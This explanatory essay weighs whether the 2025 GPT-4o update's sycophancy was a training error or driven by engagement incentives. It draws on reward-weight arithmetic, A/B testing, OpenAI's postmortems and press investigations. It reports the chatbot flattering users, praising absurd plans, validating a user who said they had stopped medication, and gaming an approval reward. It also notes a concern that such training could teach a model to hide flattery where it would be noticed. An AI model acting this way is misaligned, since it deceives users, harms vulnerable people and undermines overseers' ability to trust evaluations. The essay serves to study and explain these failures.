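# Training Error or Engagement Incentive: How to Judge AI Companies' Explanations of Sycophancy and Similar Flaws

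## Sycophancy, engagement and how a chatbot update is made

AI chatbots sometimes flatter their users by praising weak ideas or by siding with them in a quarrel after hearing only their account. Researchers call this sycophancy. When it turns up in a popular product, the company usually says that something went wrong in training. Critics usually answer that flattery keeps people coming back, so the company had a reason to let it happen. The question is how someone without access to the company's records can tell which explanation is true.

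The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered people too much. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reported that OpenAI had picked this version after a trial in which people were more likely to come back to it daily.

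### What counts as sycophancy

In everyday use, the word "sycophancy" carries an accusation. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace it to ancient Athens, where it described people who used false accusations for personal advantage, and they note that it assumes a human being with a motive. With chatbots the motive is in dispute, so a usable definition has to describe behaviour alone. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which the model agrees, praises or validates when the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance.

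A reply can agree with a user without being sycophantic, as one of their examples shows. A tenant's daughter has developed breathing trouble after the landlord ignored black mould for six months, and the tenant plans to open several accounts to destroy the landlord's online ratings. The sycophantic reply sympathises, says other tenants should know what they are getting into, and doesn't object to the plan. The better reply sympathises as warmly and says the anger makes sense, but it distinguishes an honest warning from fake reviews and suggests one detailed, documented review and perhaps a report to the housing authorities. Both replies rightly agree with the tenant about the landlord, but the first is sycophantic because it also goes along with the fake reviews.

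An investigator therefore learns little from counting how often a model agrees until somebody has judged whether the user was right. That judgement is hardest in personal matters, where there is no answer key. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing ones where the community had decided the writer was at fault. On average, the 11 models tested told the writer that he or she was not at fault in 51% of these cases. The forum's verdict is only a proxy for the truth, but a few mistaken verdicts are unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

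### From pre-trained model to launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the model behind ChatGPT, and Meta's published methods are broadly similar. Engineers start with a pre-trained model, a neural network that has learned to continue text by processing enormous amounts of it. In the next step, called supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to produce answers like those in a broad set of good examples written by people or existing models.

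Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less so. Each kind of score is a reward signal, and a company normally uses several. OpenAI asks, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit its Model Spec (the company's published framework for how its models should behave), and whether users like them. In the simplest arrangement the total reward for a response is a weighted sum,

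R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where each r is the score on one signal and each w is the weight the company gives it.

Companies seldom publish the weights. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), another Meta study, gives them for an experiment. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The researchers then added a prediction of whether the user would react to the response with a heart emoji, weighted at 0.1 in one version of the model and 0.3 in another. (They applied each signal to its own set of prompts rather than adding up three scores for every response, but the weights still determined how hard training pushed in each direction.) With the heart signal at 0.3, helpfulness still has a weight of 0.7, but its share of the total falls from 70% to about 54% (0.7 ÷ 1.3). A company can therefore weaken a signal by adding others, without changing that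 signal's own weight. OpenAI's explanation of the April 2025 update describes this kind of weakening.

The finished candidate first goes through offline tests, which involve no live users. These consist of question sets on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, along with safety evaluations. Staff also talk to the model to catch what the test sets miss, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". The company then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to some randomly chosen users and comparing their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one. Because the assignment is random, the company can attribute a difference in behaviour to the model with some confidence. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for Meta's social chatbots, with A/B tests that typically put 10% of traffic in each group and measured results over a week.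 Finally, people at the company review all the evidence and decide whether to launch.

OpenAI lists the hands-on checks before the A/B test, but the order can vary. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in April 2025 engineers made many candidates, narrowed them to a handful using intelligence and safety scores, and ran A/B tests on those. They showed the winner, which staff called HH, to the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone only after these tests, and that team thought HH felt off. A check this late is at a disadvantage because anyone who objects is opposing a version that has already won the A/B tests.

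### Two places where user behaviour comes in

Users' behaviour can shape a chatbot during training or at the launch decision. In training, the company turns users' reactions into a reward signal, and the model shifts towards responses that earn good reactions. At the launch decision, the candidate models are already finished, and users' behaviour in the A/B test helps the company decide which one to release to everyone else. Both happened with the April 2025 update. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, and it also says it launched the model because of positive signals from users who had tried it.

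Reinforcement learning requires a score for every response the model writes, including those no user will ever see, so engineers train a second model to predict how a user would have reacted. A launch criterion requires only a total for each version at the end of the test. Return rate, the share of users who come back within a day, a week or a month, therefore suits the launch decision much better than it suits training. Someone who opens the app on Thursday is not reacting to any particular sentence from Tuesday, and Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals like this can be much harder to model than a reaction to a single response. If return rate has influenced a chatbot's character, it more likely did so through the launch decision.

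A company could truthfully say that it never trains on usage and still choose, for each update, the candidate model that brought the most people back, so its denial doesn't show that engagement had no influence on the model. Removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from training wouldn't change how the company chooses between candidates.

The same measurement can be used both to train a model and to decide whether to release it. Han and colleagues used predicted heart reactions as a training reward, and also proposed using them to block the release of any version that would receive fewer hearts. The predictions were accurate enough for this, because across ten earlier versions the average predicted score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts later measured in A/B tests. Nie and colleagues used A/B tests to choose training methods as well as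 models, and changed their reinforcement-learning algorithm because the new one produced more engagement. A usage figure can therefore influence training without being a reward signal.

### Approval, preference and return

Engagement, strictly speaking, is how much and how often people use a product. People arguing about chatbots tend to use the word for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and choices between side-by-side responses too, although these record opinions about responses and don't directly measure use.

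Thumbs data measures approval, which can rise because answers have improved. OpenAI reasonably notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can reward only what looks right to them. Han and colleagues found that hearts, a similar signal, often went to factual answers that users perceived as correct, and that the model they trained to predict hearts was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. Timing also distorts the signal. Nie and colleagues observed that people tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they exchange thanks and good wishes with the model, and often skip it when the model has asked a clarifying question. A model could therefore gain approval by being pleasant and asking fewer clarifying questions.

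In a side-by-side comparison, the user sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. This is a better test in one respect, because the user can see an alternative. But the user still chooses before acting on either answer, and a person in the middle of a quarrel may prefer the response that takes their side. It is still unclear how strong this preference is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a modest preference for the more agreeable response in three datasets of human choices.

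Companies defend return rate more readily than any other measure. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent and clicks, and says the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because returning shows that the product is useful. Often it does, but people also return out of habit or loneliness, or because they enjoy hearing that they were right, and the return rate is the same whatever the reason.

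Cheng and colleagues tested the last of these possibilities. They had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives, over eight rounds of chat, with a model set up to be either sycophantic or not. Those who got the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. The sycophantic model therefore increased both approval and the wish to return, while giving worse advice by any ordinary standard. The experiment recorded what people intended after one session, not whether they came back. In the trial of HH, users preferred the responses and did return more often, but the evidence for this is what four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who give no figures.

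Users' approval of a chatbot's replies is loosely correlated with whether they return. Han and colleagues looked at whether new users of Meta's assistant were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of heart reactions on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. The analysis made some allowance for how heavily people used the assistant on the first day, but these are still correlations, and contented people may simply click more and stay longer. Proof that a company trained on thumbs data therefore does not prove that it trained its chatbot to make users return.

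Measures of usage need the same care. Nie and colleagues report "breadth", the average share of periods in the test window in which a user was active, and "depth", the total amount of activity divided by the number of people who were active at all. If ten people send 5 messages each and ten others send 45 each, depth is 25 messages. If the ten light users then stop using the product, depth rises to 45, even though nobody has sent more messages. Breadth would fall, so it is worth asking for both numbers when a company quotes only one.

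### Three accounts and the postmortem

On the training-error account, the flattery was a technical mistake that the company did not want. On the commercial-pressure account, the company produced or knowingly tolerated the flattery because it raised usage. On the selection account, a company that keeps choosing models by approval and usage figures will get flattering ones even if nobody intends it.

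All three explanations fit the same chat transcripts. They differ on what staff knew, which figures they looked at, and what they would have done if the figures had shown the opposite. Most of the evidence on these points is internal to the company.

The public normally gets a postmortem, the company's own account of what went wrong and why. OpenAI published two on GPT-4o within about a week of the launch. In the longer one, OpenAI concedes that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that it launched the model anyway. The company also says that users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but it does not publish the test figures or the weight given to the thumbs signal, and outsiders cannot work out either from using the product.

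Other sources are scarce. Nie and colleagues, writing from inside the industry, say that the development of conversational AI "remains largely opaque". Even Han and colleagues, who published their reward weights, redacted the numbers on their chart of heart reactions across versions. Employees can fill some gaps, but a number of those who talked to Hill and Valentino-DeVries insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs.

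## The case that it was a training error

The training-error account rests mainly on two posts by OpenAI, a short one on 29 April 2025 and a much longer one on 2 May. OpenAI had an obvious interest in how the episode was explained, so its wording needs a close reading. But the posts contain most of the technical detail that outsiders have.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It expected the change to be fairly subtle and gave it one paragraph in its release notes. According to that paragraph, which the technology site BGR reprinted, the new version was better at deciding when to save memories and at solving science and mathematics problems. OpenAI also mentioned "subtle changes" to the way the model responded.

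The changes were obvious to users. When one user showed ChatGPT a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick, it called the idea genius and recommended investing $30,000. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) records a more worrying exchange, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly.

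OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and says that by Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions it puts before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old model back first and paying users later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

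The system prompt was briefly suspected of causing the problem, but OpenAI later confirmed that its instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" was not the cause. Other people reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had written that the company launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) posted leaked copies of the old and new prompts in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The new prompt told the model to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", as a stopgap until the rollback was complete.

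A member of staff publicly gave the wrong cause just before the company settled on another. This slightly favours the training-error account, because it looks more like people still searching for a fault than like a prepared story.

### What changed in training

Each update to GPT-4o combined many adjustments. Engineers tested these separately, merged them into one model and then evaluated the result. The candidate improvements for the April update involved user feedback, memory and fresher training data, among others. In its May post, OpenAI says that each had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

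The company describes only one of the changes in any detail, an additional reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse because it sometimes favours agreeable replies. The company does not explain what the primary signal measures.

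An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that training uses only the primary signal and thumbs, with weights that sum to 1, and that a user has asked about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs. A flattering reply scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.9 on thumbs. If the weight on thumbs is w, the totals are

honest reply: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

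flattering reply: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

When the weight on thumbs feedback, w, is 0.2, the honest reply scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. The two tie at 0.7 when w = 1/3, and above that the flattering reply wins. At 0.4 it leads by 0.72 to 0.68. An engineer who doubled the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 simply to make more use of feedback would have trained the model to flatter without meaning to.

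The thumbs weight needed to favor flattery depends on how far apart the replies score. If the honest reply leads by a on the primary signal and the flattering reply leads by b on thumbs, the flattering reply scores higher overall once the thumbs weight w exceeds a/(a + b). In the example, that is 0.2/0.6, or one third. If the honest reply led by only 0.05 on the primary signal, a thumbs weight of about 11% would be enough.

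Extending the example shows how changes that look safe separately can fail together. Suppose the primary signal keeps a weight of 1 and engineers add other signals to it. If they add thumbs ratings at a weight of 0.4, the honest reply still scores higher than the flattering one, by 1.00 to 0.96. If they instead add a different signal at a weight of 0.3, on which the honest reply scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.7, the honest reply again has the higher total, by 0.95 to 0.81. If they add both, the flattering reply scores higher, by 1.17 to 1.15. OpenAI has not said whether the memory and data changes affected the reward, so the arithmetic shows only that its explanation is coherent.

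The arithmetic also shows a weakness in OpenAI's wording, because a new signal that scored both replies equally would dilute the primary signal but could never put the flattering reply ahead. Dilution could matter if the model already leaned towards flattery before reinforcement learning began. Otherwise, something in the update must have rewarded flattery, and the thumbs signal is the only candidate that OpenAI describes as doing so.

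In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Nathan Lambert (2025), who writes about how companies train language models, makes an informed guess about part of the mechanism. A textbook reward model learns from pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings apply to single responses, so he infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict them. He thinks this predictor was too easy to over-optimise, meaning that the chatbot could keep raising its predicted score without giving better answers. He says reinforcement learning with several rewards will always optimise the simplest one. "Always" is probably too strong, but a warmer tone is surely easier to learn than better judgement about business plans.

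Memory has a smaller part in OpenAI's account. ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations with the same user, and the company has seen cases in which this made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert points out that this is hard to test before launch, because testers would need to invent users with realistic histories and could never cover the full range.

### Why the tests did not stop it

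OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its pre-deployment checks. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as models that mirror the user and users who come to rely on them emotionally, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. Its safety evaluations concentrated on harm done by malicious users rather than on models that encourage well-meaning users in bad ideas.

The tests OpenAI did run, including the A/B test, generally looked good. The main warning came from the expert testers, some of whom felt the model was slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some were concerned about a change in tone and style. They may well have noticed the flattery without having a name for it.

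OpenAI followed the favourable figures rather than the testers' impressions, which it describes in the May post as the wrong decision. It also promises to treat personality and other behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results look good.

Lambert finds the decision easy to understand. He estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check before release, nearly all of them favourable, and researchers are trained to trust measurements over gut feeling. Willison is less forgiving and thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting test results over the testers' judgment.

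Relying on the A/B test is also a problem for another reason, whatever OpenAI's motives. OpenAI says it normally looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in such tests. If the model's training rewarded replies that earn thumbs-up clicks, a good score on those ratings is mostly evidence that the training worked, and poor evidence that the replies were good for users. OpenAI comes close to admitting this when it says its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals".

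Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad that the company said plainly that it had run no sycophancy tests. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he argues that OpenAI didn't know the model was disobeying its goals because it hadn't run the right tests. This is a serious criticism, but it is also a version of the training-error account, because it faults OpenAI for failing to look for the behavior rather than for seeing it and approving it.

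### The argument for an honest mistake

OpenAI had said publicly that it did not want this behaviour. The version of its *Model Spec* (2025) in force at the launch was two weeks old and included a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", which told the model to act as a firm sounding board for users' ideas "rather than a sponge that doles out praise". The examples set a strict standard. In one, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about a late-night McRib, and a warm reply counts as a violation because it does not mention that the poem lacks the usual 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The April model's reply to the excrement-on-a-stick plan clearly failed that standard. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*, a report on the expanded Spec that OpenAI released that February, shows that the aim was public well before the update.

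The Spec was more than a public statement, because it also informs the reward signals. But OpenAI warned in the Spec that its production models did "not yet fully reflect" it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their makers' published rules, cites the April update as an example of the remaining gap. One might also have expected a company that really cared about avoiding sycophancy to test for it. The Spec is good evidence of what its writers wanted, but weaker evidence about the people who approved the launch, who may have cared more about other things.

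The flattery also embarrassed the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the new personality annoying and promised to fix it (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*). Screenshots of absurd praise circulated for days. If OpenAI had meant to hold users' attention with flattery, it would presumably have wanted flattery that people did not notice. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, observed that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was so bad at it (VentureBeat, 2025, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*).

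This is a strong argument that nobody at OpenAI wanted flattery this crude. It is a much weaker argument against the suspicion that the company would have been content with milder flattery, which would not have embarrassed it.

The speed of the withdrawal offers only weak support for the training-error account. By Lambert's reckoning, the whole episode lasted about three and a half days. A company that valued the extra usage above everything else could have kept the model and toned it down with a new system prompt. OpenAI did change the prompt, but then removed the model altogether. By then, however, the complaints had become very loud. Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected people in AI believed the change was intentional and that OpenAI reversed it only because of the reaction. A quick rollback after a public outcry fits their view too.

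The admissions in the May post count for more. OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had no test for it, and that it launched despite doubts among some of its own experts. A company writing purely to protect itself would have left out the doubts, which outsiders had no easy way of discovering. Willison, who had found the April post "relatively thin", was delighted with the May one and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage. Still, OpenAI is confessing to poor judgement, which a company would much rather admit than knowingly trading users' interests for growth.

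Lambert gives the best independent argument for honest error. He accepts that companies face pressure to increase retention as competition grows. But he has talked to leading people who train model behaviour at several AI companies, and he says retention "isn't remotely on their radar". He says they are busy with more immediate problems, such as getting models to answer reasonable questions on sensitive topics. He also notes that longer use costs OpenAI money, because every reply takes computing power. He thinks too many people saw malice in a simple error of training and evaluation.

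Lambert's testimony is useful because he knows the field and does not work for the company. But it concerns the people who do the training, and usage figures could still have influenced the launch decision. He describes the A/B tests as measuring engagement time as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said in a Reddit Q&A hours after the rollback that the sycophancy was not intentional. According to VentureBeat's summary of her answers, her team had given too much weight to short-term feedback such as thumbs-up clicks and "didn't bake in enough nuance". Her account adds little independent support, since she was speaking for the company, but it matches both posts.

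### Do the two posts agree?

The posts seem to conflict on an important point, whether OpenAI was already using thumbs data in training before this update. In the April post, OpenAI says that its general method for teaching models to apply the Model Spec includes "incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback". This suggests that the practice was established and that the mistake was in how much weight short-term feedback received this time. In the May post, OpenAI says that the update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on thumbs data, which suggests that the signal was new.

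Knowledgeable readers took the May wording to mean that OpenAI was adding a reward based on thumbs-up data for the first time. Willison was surprised, because OpenAI had been collecting the clicks for a couple of years. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, read the wording the same way. He welcomed the explanation but thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

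The statements are consistent if OpenAI had already used thumbs data in less direct ways. Engineers can use the clicks to find conversations that went badly, to pick examples for supervised fine-tuning, or to help train a general reward model that also draws on other sources. In April 2025, OpenAI would then have made the same clicks a separate reward signal. The release note for the August 2024 update to GPT-4o supports this reading. In it, OpenAI wrote that it was revising its training data and "experimenting with new research methods based on user feedback". So some kind of user feedback was shaping the model at least eight months before the April 2025 update, although the note doesn't mention thumbs.

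"Additional" could also mean that OpenAI already had one thumbs-based reward and added another. Or the April post could have been written in a hurry and mistakenly described a new practice as an old one. The earlier explanation, that thumbs data moved from an indirect role to a direct one, seems most likely because it doesn't require either post to be wrong.

The flaw looks more accidental if the direct thumbs reward was new. In that case, OpenAI tried something that went badly and withdrew the model. If thumbs had been rewarding the model for some time, earlier versions ran the same risk and the company had longer to notice. In his first public comment, quoted by Willison, Altman said that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic. This points towards an older problem, because a reward signal introduced in late April cannot explain flattery in the update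 before it. OpenAI's later *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company also adjusted the system prompt of the older version that stayed in service after the rollback, which may be another sign of an older problem. Both posts deal only with the last update.

OpenAI also describes the purpose of the update differently in the two posts. In April it says it was trying to improve the default personality and make it more intuitive, while in May it lists feedback, memory and fresher data. An update this large could easily have had all of these aims. But OpenAI did not tell users in any of its launch descriptions that it was changing how it used their feedback, and it concedes that its release notes did not contain enough information.

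### What OpenAI left out

The causal claims in the May post are hedged throughout. OpenAI calls them an "early assessment" and says that the changes "may have played a part". That is proper caution a week after the launch. But Georgetown Law's authors found at the end of July that the company had still published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to check them. Several missing facts would help to decide between the accounts:

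- The weights. OpenAI does not say how much the thumbs signal counted for, how much the primary signal counted for before and after, or who set the figures. A large weight on thumbs would suggest that somebody badly wanted users' approval. A small one would make an unforeseen interaction more believable.
- Ablations. OpenAI tested the changes one at a time, and such tests cannot reveal a fault that appears only in combination. The informative experiment is to retrain the full update without the thumbs signal, then without the memory changes, and so on, and measure the flattery each time. OpenAI does not report having done this, so its ranking of the causes is an informed opinion.
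- The size of the effect. There is no figure in either post for how often the withdrawn model flattered people or how much worse it was than the version before.
- The results of the A/B test. OpenAI says it normally looks at thumbs, at side-by-side preferences and at "usage patterns". It reports only that people seemed to like the model. It does not say which usage figures it examined, whether they rose, or whether they influenced the decision.
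- The decision itself. Georgetown Law's authors ask who approved the launch, what threshold the model had to meet, and what internal messages reveal about the company's knowledge of the risk. The posts give no names and no threshold, nor do they reveal how many testers had doubts or how strongly they put them.

Some of this may be commercially sensitive, and a company might reasonably keep its exact weights from competitors. That is a weaker reason to withhold the size of the effect, because OpenAI soon published such numbers for other models. The GPT-5 system card, issued in August 2025, reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052. In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy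 score as a reward signal in training GPT-5.

These results support the training-error account in one way, because OpenAI worked to remove a trait that critics say it profited from. They also show that within about three months of the rollback, the company could measure sycophancy both offline and in live traffic. OpenAI therefore seems to have lacked a test in April more because of its priorities than because of technical difficulty. It could presumably have run the same offline test on the withdrawn version, but the system card has no score for that version.

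Critics who accept OpenAI's account of the mechanism still doubt that the problem is a bug with a simple fix. Adler told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that training a model against sycophancy might only teach it to avoid flattery "when it'll be obvious". Sanmi Koyejo, who studies trustworthy AI at Stanford, told her that a full solution would need substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI first proposed a more modest remedy, saying in its April post that it would revise how it used feedback to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". It did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward in training, or explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction. If it measures whether people come back, the remedy would give more weight to the figure that critics of the launch distrust.

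## The case that it was commercial pressure

OpenAI began measuring how often people came back to ChatGPT about two years before the April 2025 update. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired an audience-measurement firm to track use by the hour, day, week and month. "This was controversial at the time," he said. OpenAI's researchers were used to judging their work by how impressive a demonstration was, and some asked him why it mattered whether people used the product.

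By April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important yardstick. Turley, formerly of Dropbox and Instacart, was overseeing the GPT-4o update. The version called HH won the A/B tests, with users returning to it more often. The tone team, called Model Behavior, then objected that it validated users in over-the-top language and was too eager to keep the conversation going. The second complaint, which does not appear in OpenAI's posts, matters because prolonging conversations looks a lot like engagement-seeking.

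OpenAI released HH anyway. After the outcry it went back to GG, the late March version, which according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries was also sycophantic. They report that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. So the company knowingly left a presumably milder form of the flaw in service, though the reported reason was to preserve the model's capabilities, not to increase usage.

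GPT-5, which validated users less, became the default model in August. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling all staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

Together, these facts make a serious case. OpenAI chose to measure return visits, picked a candidate that did well on that measure and overrode the team whose job was to notice a bad tone. When it later shipped a less flattering model that users liked less, management declared an emergency and set a target for daily use. This can count as commercial pressure even if nobody ordered flattery, but only if managers accepted the flattery because they wanted the growth. If they instead took the growth as proof that HH was a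 better product, they made an error of judgement, which is roughly what OpenAI says happened.

### Who stands behind each claim

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees over the whole investigation, some of whom spoke with the company's approval. Any single claim about the launch comes from far fewer people, and several claims are not attributed to anyone.

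| Claim | Source given | OpenAI's posts of April and May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The company has tracked usage since early 2023 | Turley, by name | No mention |
| Return rate was an important yardstick by April 2025 | None | "Usage patterns" are among the things it normally checks |
| Users preferred HH and were likelier to return to it daily | Four employees, unnamed | Users seemed to like the model; no figures |
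| Model Behavior said HH felt off | One member of the team, unnamed | Some expert testers felt it was slightly off |
| The team opened a Slack channel about sycophancy | Three employees, unnamed | No tester explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Metrics outweighed the warning | None | Agrees, and calls the decision wrong |
| Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked | None | Broadly agrees, naming thumbs data |
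| GG was sycophantic as well | Altman's public remark about "the last couple of" updates | No mention |
| Turley declared a Code Orange in October | Four employees with access to Slack, unnamed | Later than the posts |
| The memo set a goal of 5% more daily users | None separately; probably the same four | Later than the posts |

The main new detail is the rise in daily return, which OpenAI's posts leave out. Four sources is a good number for such a claim, though they may all have been remembering the same dashboard or meeting. No figure is given, so the increase could have been a fraction of a percentage point.

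The two versions conflict over the Slack channel. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, while three employees say that Model Behavior set up a channel to discuss it, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries place before the launch decision. The channel may have been separate from formal testing, or the reporters may have supplied the word for complaints that staff had phrased differently. But if staff were already calling the problem sycophancy before 25 April, OpenAI's statement was misleading on the point most relevant to what it knew. The dates on the channel's messages could show whether they were.

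Accounts also differ on which model OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names a version from November 2024. If that is right, GG's flattery is irrelevant to what happened after the rollback. GG seems more likely, because the reporters who name it had sources inside the company and because OpenAI later had to adjust the restored version's system prompt.

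None of this shows that OpenAI used return rate as a reward in training. According to the investigation, the training went wrong because of its use of exchanges that users liked, which is a measure of approval. Daily return was measured later, in the A/B test of the finished candidates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the company "turned a dial" that made usage go up, but they identify no single setting that did this, and their opening paragraph says that the company destabilised some users "inadvertently". Citing the investigation as proof that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to be addictive overstates what it reports.

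### Training on users' choices

Two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal published more evidence about training. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes a method that staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people two responses side by side millions of times a day, and engineers turned their choices into a signal for training GPT-4o. The article's sources are unnamed people involved in the training.

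Early versions trained heavily in this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors pick which of two anonymous models' answers they prefer. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, so OpenAI was training on some form of user preference about a year before the April update. That fits the reading of OpenAI's posts in which the company already used feedback in other ways and added the thumbs signal in April 2025.

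Daily use also rose. Schechner and colleagues report that internal dashboards showed GPT-4o's contribution to the number of daily active users, and that the company touted the increase to employees in town-hall meetings and on Slack. One person who worked on the model called it "a 'wow' bump". Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates, according to people who worked on the model.

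This account is the closest the public record comes to showing that OpenAI knowingly accepted risk in exchange for more usage. It describes staff who knew that training on users' preferences was associated with a large rise in daily use, had heard objections, and continued. Usage could have influenced training without being a reward, if engineers saw the usage figures and trained harder on preferences. But the only source for the size of the increase is one anonymous person, and nobody has said how much of it came from flattery and how much from answers that were clearer or better suited to what people wanted. It is also not known whether the objections were about flattery in particular.

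OpenAI's conduct after April is easier to judge, because by then it knew the risk. It had declared a "code orange" over sycophancy in the spring, and it says it changed its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful. In December 2025, with Google's Gemini gaining on ChatGPT, Altman declared a "code red" and asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". His memo cited the top of the LM Arena rankings as an example of where the company should be. Schechner and colleagues report that he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of using these signals and could now enjoy the benefits. A spokeswoman told them that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

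OpenAI returned to the same kind of training signal eight months after blaming user feedback for a public failure, and it did so under competitive pressure. This makes it more believable that commercial pressure explains the risks OpenAI is willing to take. It is indirect evidence about the April 2025 decision, because the people who approved HH might have acted differently had they seen the failure coming.

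### What OpenAI knew before April 2025

OpenAI employees had worried about emotional attachment to chatbots since 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Many users of Replika, an AI companion app built on OpenAI's technology, fell in love with their companions. Adler, who then worked on safety and policy research, recalled users writing that they needed their Replikas to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

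Staff argued about this in memos and on Slack. Krueger and others thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, while some colleagues said adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She and Adler both spoke under their own names, which makes these the best-attributed warnings in the record. But the warnings concerned dependence on companion chatbots, which is a different fault from flattery, even if the two reinforce each other.

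A more immediate sign came in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman passed the emails to a few lieutenants. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said on the record that this put the behaviour "on our radar". HH came out the following month.

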